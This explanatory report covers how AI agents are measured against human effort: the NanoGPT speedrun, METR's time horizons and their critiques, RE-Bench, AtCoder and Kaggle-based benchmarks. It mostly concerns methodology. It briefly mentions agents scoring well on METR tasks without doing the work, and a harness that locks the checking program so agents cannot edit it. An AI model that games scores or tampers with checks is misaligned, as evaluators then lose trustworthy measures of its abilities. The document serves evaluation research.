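# Measuring AI agents against accumulated human effort on public challenges

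## What does it mean to measure an AI agent against accumulated human work?

Some technical contests stay open for years and keep a public, dated record of every improvement people make. Since 2025, researchers have used these records to evaluate AI systems. They give a system the best solution from a past date, then compare its improvements with those people made from that date onward. They want to learn how much human work an AI result equals, which ordinary AI tests seldom measure.

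An agent is an AI model, today nearly always a large language model, that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs experiments, reads the output and chooses what to try next. The software, instructions and limits within which it works are called a harness. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report from Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes a typical harness. Each agent received a code repository, a rulebook, a single opening message and a machine with eight processors, but no internet access. Claimed improvements counted only if they passed a checking program that the agent could not edit. A different rulebook or a smaller machine could change the same model's score, so a score measures the model and harness together.

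A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Benchmarks make it easy to rank agents against one another, but the scores are hard to interpret alone. If an agent makes a program run 10 percent faster, that could match an afternoon's work by a competent engineer or a year's work by a specialist team. To tell which, evaluators need a human baseline, which is the human result, time or cost that they compare with the agent's.

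The obvious way to get a human baseline is to pay people to do the same tasks and time them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has done this often. In one task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers took about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. Much longer tasks are harder to time because few experts will set aside a month for a test, and those who do have to be paid. In a July 2026 review of benchmarks for AI research and development, METR (2026) found that most had no human baseline, or only a score for what people managed in 8 or 40 hours. Agents now run for longer than that, including some of Prime Intellect's, which ran for eight days.

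People have already done the work in a long-running public contest, so evaluators don't have to hire anyone for a test. They still have to work out how much effort the contest's history contains and how to compare an agent's work with it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-studied case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that the researcher Keller Jordan set up to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as training a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and the training must run on one machine with eight H100s, Nvidia processors made for AI work.

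Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads a passage and, at every point, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the average, over all the tokens that actually came next, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave them:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A perfect predictor would score zero. At a loss of 3.28, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 1 in 27. According to the project's public repository, *modded-nanogpt*, the organisers chose 3.28 to match Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the small GPT-2, and the contest started from his training code.

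The rules give contestants a lot of freedom. Under the November 2024 version, which the developer BlinkDL preserved in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, contestants had to reach the target loss with no more than 124 million active parameters per token. They could not change how the program fed training and validation text to the model, except for the batch size (how much text it processes at once). Beyond that, "anything is fair game". The later task description omits the parameter count and refers only to "a neural network", so the 124 million figure describes the contest's original model but not necessarily every winning entry.

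A record is an accepted improvement on the best previous time. To submit one, a contestant opens a pull request (a public proposal to change the shared code) and attaches logs of the training runs. Because the same code ends at a slightly different loss each time, the rules in *modded-nanogpt* require that the average loss over repeated runs be at or below 3.28 at a significance level of p < 0.01. Roughly, code whose true average loss is above 3.28 should pass by luck less than one time in a hundred.

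A record from May 2026 shows what this involves. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a student's account of a Yale course project with Andrew Xu and Ben Xu, describes about two dozen ideas, most of which made results worse. The team ran each idea once, dropped about a third after that run, and ran most of the rest eight times. The idea that worked was a small correction to the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. It lowered the loss slightly, and the team used that gain to cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Without the correction, the shorter schedule failed, with an average loss of 3.283. With it, the average over ten runs was 3.2787, and the team put the p-value at about 0.0014. Jordan handled the validation. The work lowered the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

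That is an improvement of less than 1 percent, which would seem negligible on a benchmark without a history. In June 2024, one record had cut the time by 30 percent with a more modern architecture and a better-tuned learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The same percentage improvement can take very different amounts of work depending on when in the contest it came. METR later estimated that records since January 2025 took around 16 hours of labour for each 1 percent improvement.

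### From 45 minutes to under seven seconds

The starting run, on 28 May 2024, took 45 minutes. BlinkDL's copy of the history lists 24.9 minutes on 4 October, when Jordan and collaborators introduced a new optimizer, Muon, and 7.2 minutes by 10 November. An optimizer is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record was about 3 minutes in January 2025, changed little until July, and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. By March 2026, in METR's count, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup in under two years.

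The contest has since moved much faster. One record combined several changes and cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9. Then, on 28 October 2026, Brunborg announced a time of 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). The method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a large lookup table of which tokens tend to follow which short sequences in the training data. The model receives the most likely continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. According to Brunborg, all the earlier records since January 2025 had together cut the time by 81 percent, and this record cut the remaining time by 83 percent.

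Jumps of that size affect how well the history works as a yardstick. In July, METR listed regular progress among the properties that make a contest suitable, and judged that the speedrun's progress had been fairly regular over the previous year. Progress in autumn 2026 was not. If evaluators estimated progress per hour of work from the many small records up to spring 2026, their estimate may hold for that period but be of little use for later progress.

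Some changes in the list of records also come from how runs were timed or which software version they used. In Brunborg's version, the time rises twice in mid-2025, from 176 seconds to 180.8, because the organisers changed the timing method and then the software version. Soon afterwards it falls by more than 4 seconds because of a software upgrade alone. Hardware also affects the times. When METR reran the code of a March 2026 record, officially 85.56 seconds, it ran slightly slower. Evaluators therefore do better to time the starting record again on their own machines than to copy the official figure.

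### Seconds and steps

The speedrun has more than one track, and results from different tracks are easy to confuse. The history above is from the main timed track. A medium track has the same form but starts from a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 and has a target loss of 2.92.

In the optimizer track, also called Track 3, the rules fix the model, its architecture and the data, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, such as the learning rate and the parameters' initial values. The score is the number of training steps, or updates to the model's parameters, needed to reach the target loss, regardless of clock time.

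This changes which improvements help. On the timed track, a contestant can win by rewriting low-level code so that the processors waste less time, or by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, an upgrade that cut the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0 in October 2024. Neither change would save any steps on the optimizer track. A method that doubled the computation in every step would carry no penalty there, but would probably be hopeless on the timed track.

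Step counts can't be compared directly between the two tracks either. The Yale team's timed record used a schedule of 1,410 steps, because people on that track had spent two years changing the architecture as well. On the optimizer track, the best human result in mid-May 2026 was 2,990 steps. By August the organisers had accepted a tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, and the latest claim, in a pull request still undecided, was 2,600. People have worked on the optimizer track for much less time, but it is a cleaner test of one kind of research, and its narrow rules give an agent fewer ways to gain from plain engineering.

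### METR's proposal

In April 2026, METR argued for using such contests to judge agents. Its method is to start agents from a chosen point in a contest's history and compare their progress with the human effort made from the same point. The solution an agent is given at the start is called the starting record. METR argued that a contest is suitable when the task resembles real AI research, when many contributors have left a rich enough history to give a rough sense of the effort involved, and when agents can compete under conditions comparable to people's.

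One of the three uses METR saw for these contests is comparing the kinds of ideas that people and agents have. Every speedrun record comes with its code and a description, so a reader can judge whether a contribution was a routine adjustment or something new. Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. It also noted that they looked much like a random draw of recent human records. Four cases are too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas than people or whether deep ideas are just rare.

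Public contests can also provide human baselines. METR maintains a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Such a measure requires hard tasks for which evaluators know how impressive a given score is. Contests where people have worked for months or years can supply these tasks at levels of effort that no timed test has reached.

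The remaining use is to run agents on large budgets. In April, METR wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone running agents at scale on this kind of task, so nobody knew whether more spending would keep producing progress. Public results from other teams' agents would also help METR check its own, because if METR's agents did worse, its harness might be at fault. Then in May, Prime Intellect reported on two agents that had made about 10,000 training runs on the optimizer track, and by July METR had published six expensive runs of its own on the timed track.

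### A toy example

Suppose people compete to make a program run faster, starting from a record of 100 seconds. Over the next year they improve the record, and someone estimates how many hours they spent.

| Total human hours since the starting record | Best time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 seconds |
| 50 | 95 seconds |
| 150 | 90 seconds |
| 400 | 80 seconds |

An evaluator now gives an agent the 100-second program and withholds all the later versions. After a week, the agent reports 88 seconds. That figure comes from its luckiest run, so the evaluator runs the final program many more times and finds an average of 90.

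Starting from a record of 100 seconds, the agent reached 90 and people reached 80. The agent's share of human progress recovered is its improvement divided by the human improvement, (100 − 90) / (100 − 80), or 50 percent. Its share is smaller when measured in effort, because the later seconds took people more work to remove. People reached 90 seconds after 150 of their 400 hours, so the agent did the equivalent of 150 hours of human work, or 37.5 percent of the total. If an hour of skilled labour costs $100, those 150 hours would have cost $15,000. An agent that spent $6,000 on computing to reach 90 seconds would have been cheaper, though we can't tell from these figures whether another $6,000 would have improved its time any further.

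The choice of starting record matters just as much. If the evaluator had given the same agent the 90-second program and the agent had stopped at 88 seconds, it would have recovered 2 of the 10 seconds that people later cut, or 20 percent.

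## How is task difficulty measured in human time, and where does direct timing run out?

The toy example converted an agent's result into human hours by looking up how long people had taken to reach the same result. METR's time horizon is also in human hours, but METR gets those hours by timing people on separate tasks, and the best agents can now do most of the tasks it has timed.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

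*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples.

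To find out how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed their attempts. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of all n times), which one slow person affects less than the ordinary average. If three people succeed in 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.3. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

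They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time. The researchers choose h and β for each agent so that the predicted probabilities of success match its successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability falls as tasks get longer.

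Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the formula gives σ(−1.2) = 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23 percent. For other lengths the same curve gives:

| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
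| 64 hours | 8% |

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. In this example, that is 2.3 doublings below 4 hours, or roughly 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

The two horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) pointed out that an agent's 80 percent horizon can fall because the agent has improved at very long tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks, whether or not the agent fails them.

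The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work by itself, as people often assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50 percent horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

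### Contractors and maintainers

A task's length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of pull requests from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

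This matters for comparisons with public contests. Only 36 people set the speedrun's first 77 records, so some were returning to code they already knew. Those people were more like METR's maintainers than its contractors. An hour of their work may accomplish as much as several contractor hours, and an evaluator who counts the hours as equal could badly underrate an agent that matches the contest's progress.

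### A doubling every seven months, then faster

Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for models released since 2019 and plotted the horizons against release date. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

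The researchers trusted this rate more than any single horizon, because if the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next stays much the same. The most recent models lay above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. On the long-run trend, the central estimate for when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was mid-2029. On the faster recent trend, models could reach it in 2027 or even late 2026.

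### Experts and agents on the same problems

The time-horizon method compares agents with people only indirectly, since an agent only has to pass a task that somebody else has timed. Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared them more directly in *RE-Bench* (2024). They wrote seven machine-learning research problems and, for each one, gave people and agents the same starting solution to improve, the same machine with one to six H100s, and the same way to check their score. One problem was to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics processor.

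Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82 percent of the attempts and matched or beat a strong solution the researchers had prepared in 24 percent. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

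Those models date from 2024, and agents have improved so much since then that the scores are now only of historical interest, but the way the researchers counted time is still instructive. They added up the time spent on separate attempts and kept the best result, so 32 human hours meant the best of four experts who had each worked for eight hours. The agents could split their time into many short attempts. Most of these achieved almost nothing, but the agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found an excellent one. Both models wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried that problem.

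In *RE-Bench*, each of the four experts started from the same place, and an insight that one of them had in the seventh hour didn't help the others, so it couldn't show what people achieve when they build on each other's work. In the speedrun, everyone starts from the latest record. A contest is a less controlled comparison, but it includes this accumulated progress, which is how most research advances. The crossover between agents and people inspired a later measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement.

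### Pass marks in human hours

Agents get a continuous score on *RE-Bench* problems, but the time-horizon curve requires each attempt to be marked as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues therefore assigned each of the seven problems a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that passed had done as well as a typical expert does in a working day.

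AI laboratories have used similar thresholds in system cards, the documents they publish about the abilities and risks of new models. They choose a score that they think would take an expert a certain amount of time to reach, such as 8 or 40 hours, and check whether the model reaches it. The threshold makes a result such as a 50-fold speedup easier to interpret and gives the laboratory a clear point at which to take a risk more seriously.

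A pass gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. A model that just reaches the 8-hour mark and one that can do a month's worth of work both pass. Once every new model passes, the laboratory needs a higher mark, and to set one it has to know what people achieve in 100 or 1,000 hours. It could guess, pay people to do the work, or find a case where people have already done it.

### Running short of timed tasks

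METR's time horizon had the same problem. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. In January it had released a larger task set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or an agent could score well without doing the work.

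| | Original set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 95% interval for Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate times for the other 26. The new tasks narrowed the range of the estimated horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though the top was still more than four times the bottom. They also changed results for the same models, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. METR attributed such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

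Within weeks, even the larger set had too few hard tasks to measure a new model precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

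To estimate the 50 percent point accurately, METR needs many tasks that the agent usually solves and many that it usually fails. It had very few that Opus 4.6 usually failed, so it could rule out a horizon of 3 hours but had little evidence to distinguish 20 hours from 60.

With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

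METR could in principle hire more people, but the cost rises quickly with task length. Timing 50 new 40-hour tasks, with four attempts at each, would take 8,000 hours of expert work, more than three times the 2,529 hours of human attempts in the original study. Fifty month-long tasks would take 33,400 hours with the same number of attempts. Many of those attempts would also fail. On the original tasks of a minute or longer, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

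### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's next set of tasks, TH2, came with a report on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers also found that measuring this progress was becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as some that call for judgment, on which models did worse. METR has therefore extended its scale, but it relies more on estimates than it did for short tasks, which could be timed.

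Press reports put the new doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is a little shorter than the 131 days METR calculated in January for models since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the 3.6-month figure to The Information, along with the finding that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

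If the horizon grew at that rate from 40 hours, it would reach a working month around the middle of 2027, two years before the central estimate that Kwa and colleagues drew from the long-run trend. This assumes that difficulty increases about as much from a 40-hour task to a 160-hour one as from a 10-hour task to a 40-hour one, which may not be true for agents.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

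METR's curve has this assumption built in, since every doubling of human time has the same effect on an agent's odds of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it in October on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, and α is the AI model's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can take almost any smooth shape as long as it never falls, and it is the same for all 26 models.

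For most lengths, f was close to a straight line. But it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took people half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that took them two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The statisticians' two new models predicted results on held-back tasks better than the straight-line version did, on all 12 measures of accuracy used.

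The flat stretch mainly affects the history of the trend. The estimates changed most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but they saw no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those in the current set. If there were another flat stretch between 40 and 200 hours, a modest improvement in the models would raise horizons sharply, while on a steep stretch horizons would seem to stall.

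They could detect the flat stretch only because AI models had attempted many tasks on either side of it. METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by running the agents more often on those it has, because an agent that solves a task once usually solves it every time. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent.

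### How accurate are the human times?

The human times contain errors too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the tasks had no valid timing, for example because too few people had succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate. For the rest, METR averaged only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in 6 hours and two others give up after 10, the recorded time is 6 hours, although half of the people would have needed more than 10.

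*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for these problems. Accounting for the failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. A bigger concern is that METR's contractors might be consistently faster or slower than typical experts. If they differed from the average by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

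The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the published trend. Checking this would require data on who did which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

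Even a reliable past trend is a weak guide to the future. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found another reason for caution by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got the longer horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because Kwa and colleagues had found that agents do worse on messier tasks of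 the same length.

### Long tasks that break into short ones

The meaning of a time horizon is also in some doubt for very long tasks. METR counts something as a single task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that few real tasks of a month or a year would count as single tasks by this standard. One person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, and dividing the work among several people would only slow it down. But a team can plan a month-long software project, divide it up and work on several parts at once.

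If that is right, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might also manage much larger projects, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because understanding the whole project helps the people working on it in ways that no plan captures. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

The speedrun's history has the same ambiguity. It contains a great deal of work, but in dozens of separate records, each of which someone completed and published before the next. An agent that made the same progress would have done as much work as all those people, but it would not necessarily be able to do a single task of that length, because it could have made that progress through many short, separate improvements.

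One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring very long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, arguing that this better reflects how hard they are. A contest's dated records come close to this, since they show how long a group took to get from one result to the next. The dates alone don't show how many people worked in between, or for how many hours.

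## Which records of past human work can serve as a yardstick?

Dates alone don't show how much work people did, so evaluators have to be selective about the records they use. In July 2026, METR listed criteria for choosing a problem. METR considers resemblance to real AI research the most important. The problem should also have one clear measure of success, a history of regular progress, data on the human effort behind that progress, and a way to check new improvements cheaply. The other criteria concern the starting record and what the agent already knows.

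The NanoGPT speedrun meets most of these criteria. Its model is far smaller than any leading one, but the contest has produced research that is useful elsewhere. AI developers have widely adopted its Muon optimizer. The contest also has a single measure, training time, so evaluators do not have to decide how much extra training time a better model is worth.

Regular progress matters because evaluators use the record of human progress to convert an agent's result into human hours. Suppose people work on a program for 950 hours without success, then halve its running time in the next 50. An agent that cuts the running time by 5 percent would be credited with a little over 950 hours of human work, and one that cuts it by 45 percent with a little under 1,000. The second cut is nine times as large, but the two results differ by less than 50 hours.

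Checking a speedrun entry is fairly cheap, even with the repeated runs, whereas checking a new training method for a leading AI model might cost millions of dollars. METR warned that practical criteria such as cheap checking narrow the choice of problems and could make agents look more useful than they would be in real research. Agents can try hundreds of solutions when each test is quick and gives a clear score, but much of real research has no such tests.

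### Contests with a time limit

The Japanese company AtCoder runs programming contests on problems that have no known perfect solution, such as planning delivery routes or factory production. Around 1,000 people compete in each one for the highest score before the deadline. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of these contests into a benchmark. Of the 40, 23 lasted between 3.5 and 6 hours, and the other 17 lasted between 8 and 15 days.

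In one short contest, a program receives 1,000 food orders, chooses 50 of them and plans a route that picks up and delivers them all. If the route takes time T, the program gets 10⁸ / (1000 + T) points. A route of 9,000 units earns 10,000 points, and one of 7,000 units earns 12,500. Points from different contests aren't comparable, so the benchmark converts them to a common scale. It adds up a program's points on a set of hidden test cases and finds the rank that total would have earned on the original leaderboard. It then converts the rank into a "performance" score, usually between 0 and 3,500, with a method similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. The average human performance is 1,260.

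AtCoder also gives each contestant an overall rating, which rewards very good results and mostly ignores bad ones, to encourage people to take risks. This overstates the ability of AI models, whose results are uneven. OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8 percent of contestants, but its average performance of 1,520 was only in the top 22.3 percent. It scored at least 1,600 in 32.5 percent of the contests, while people with similar ratings did so in 56.2 percent. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using average performance instead.

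In these contests, "effort" means the time limit, which is the most that anyone could have spent. This is a good estimate for a four-hour contest, because a serious contestant will use most of the time. In a ten-day contest, one person may work for 100 hours and another for a single evening, and the leaderboard shows only their scores. Short contests therefore give more reliable estimates, but METR can already time people on tasks of that length. Timed tasks are scarce at the length of the longer contests, where the hours worked are unknown.

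The 2025 experiments gave each model four hours per contest, even in contests where people had at least eight days. o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones. According to Imajuku and colleagues, the gap arose because a person can explore only a few approaches in a few hours, while o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs, and because people with more time devised sophisticated solutions that the models struggled to match. The models' much shorter time on the long contests could also explain some of the gap.

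Scores have since risen. ALE-Agent, a system designed for these contests, wrote about 1,000 programs per contest and averaged 1,879 on a subset of ten, which put it in the top 6.8 percent. *KAPSO* (2026) reported 1,909 for another system in January, but acknowledged that results from so few contests are noisy.

AI systems have also entered live contests. In December 2025, ALE-Agent beat all 804 human contestants in a four-hour contest at a cost of about $1,300, according to its developer, Sakana AI, but its rating across all the contests it had entered was equal to 66th place. In July 2026, OpenAI entered a system in AtCoder's world finals. Finalists had two days for a single problem, with a ten-hour break in submissions overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*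 (2026) reported that OpenAI's system beat every human finalist. An OpenAI model had come second a year earlier.

Once an AI system is in first place, its rank no longer shows how far ahead it is. Przemysław Dębiak, who won the 2025 final, told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the 2026 system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. The contest can't be used to check his estimate because its record of human progress stops at the deadline.

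Another problem with recent leaderboards is that many of the people on them had help from AI. AtCoder (2025) noted in June that contestants increasingly used it for ideas, code and bug fixes. The rules allowed this as long as contestants didn't automate the whole cycle of testing and improvement. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans most such help in short contests from 29 August 2026, and AtCoder plans a separate human-only division for long ones. The contests in *ALE-Bench* ended by April 2025, so they are probably less affected, but anyone who adds newer contests will have to check which rules applied.

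### Kaggle medals

Kaggle is a website where teams compete to build models that make predictions from data, for example to identify toxic comments. OpenAI's benchmark *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 competitions chosen from 5,673 finished ones. An agent has up to 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. The benchmark then finds where the agent's score would have ranked on the original leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal by Kaggle's rules. OpenAI picked competitions whose public data it could split into new training and test sets. It expected scores on the new test sets to be comparable with the original ones, especially on average.

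What a medal represents depends on how many teams compete. The top 40 percent get at least bronze in a competition with fewer than 100 teams, but only the top 10 percent do when there are 1,000 or more. An agent could therefore win bronze by coming 20th out of 50, but in a field of 2,000 it would have to finish in the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold.

The main score is the percentage of competitions in which an agent wins any medal. In the original study, an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions, according to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7 percent with 24 hours per competition and 76.0 percent with 48, based on a single run at each time limit. Steel.dev lists 77.8 percent for another agent, Disarray, which is not in the *Pro² Agent* comparison. That comparison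 excludes entries that used feedback from the test data.

Counting medals also hides how well an agent did in each competition. Pro² Agent's 76.0 percent came from 22 bronze, 16 silver and 19 gold medals. An earlier agent, MARS+, won medals in 62.7 percent of the competitions but took gold in 33.8 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for Pro² Agent. Which agent did better depends on whether the aim is to match the best teams or to be competitive on as many problems as possible.

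Medals show that an agent did better than most teams, but the leaderboard doesn't record how long those teams worked. The benchmark also labels each competition's complexity, using OpenAI's own estimates of how long an experienced person would take to code a solution, as *When Agents Train Algorithms* explains. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) gives the bands as under 2 hours of human work for low complexity, 2 to 10 for medium and more than 10 for high. Coding a working solution can take far less time than winning a medal with it, so an evaluator who read a medal in a low-complexity competition as two hours of work could underestimate the agent badly.

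Newer tools create a bias in the other direction. An agent in 2026 can use pretrained models that didn't exist when many of the competitions closed, so it may win a medal with much less work than the original teams needed. The medal doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the agent and how much from better tools.

### Code that experts have already optimised

Software projects keep detailed histories of their code, including the changes that made it faster. Benchmarks such as GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency use these changes as tasks. They give an agent the code from before an expert improved it and use the expert's version as the reference. Evaluators can measure the agent's version and the expert's on the same machine.

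The history records what the expert changed and when, but seldom how long the work took. A ten-line change may have taken a week of finding out why a program was slow, or ten minutes of fixing an obvious mistake. In these benchmarks, effort therefore means a finished piece of work, regardless of the time spent on it.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 rely less on human work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, took 32 tasks from supercomputing competitions and scientific programs. An agent has eight hours to make a working program faster, and its score on each task is the fraction of the original running time that it saves:

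score = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

Here B is the running time of the supplied program and T is the running time of the agent's version. C is 1 if the agent's version passes every correctness check and 0 otherwise. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.9. The best of the 16 agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 67.4 percent.

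The reference in this formula is the supplied program, so the score depends on how good that program was. Liu and colleagues got one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, to run at anything from 0.29 to 2.12 times the reference speed by changing only how they built and ran it. To see whether agents were getting credit for such easy gains, they recalculated the scores against programs with better settings. Every agent's score fell, but only by 0.5 to 2.4 points, so most of the improvement came from something other than settings.

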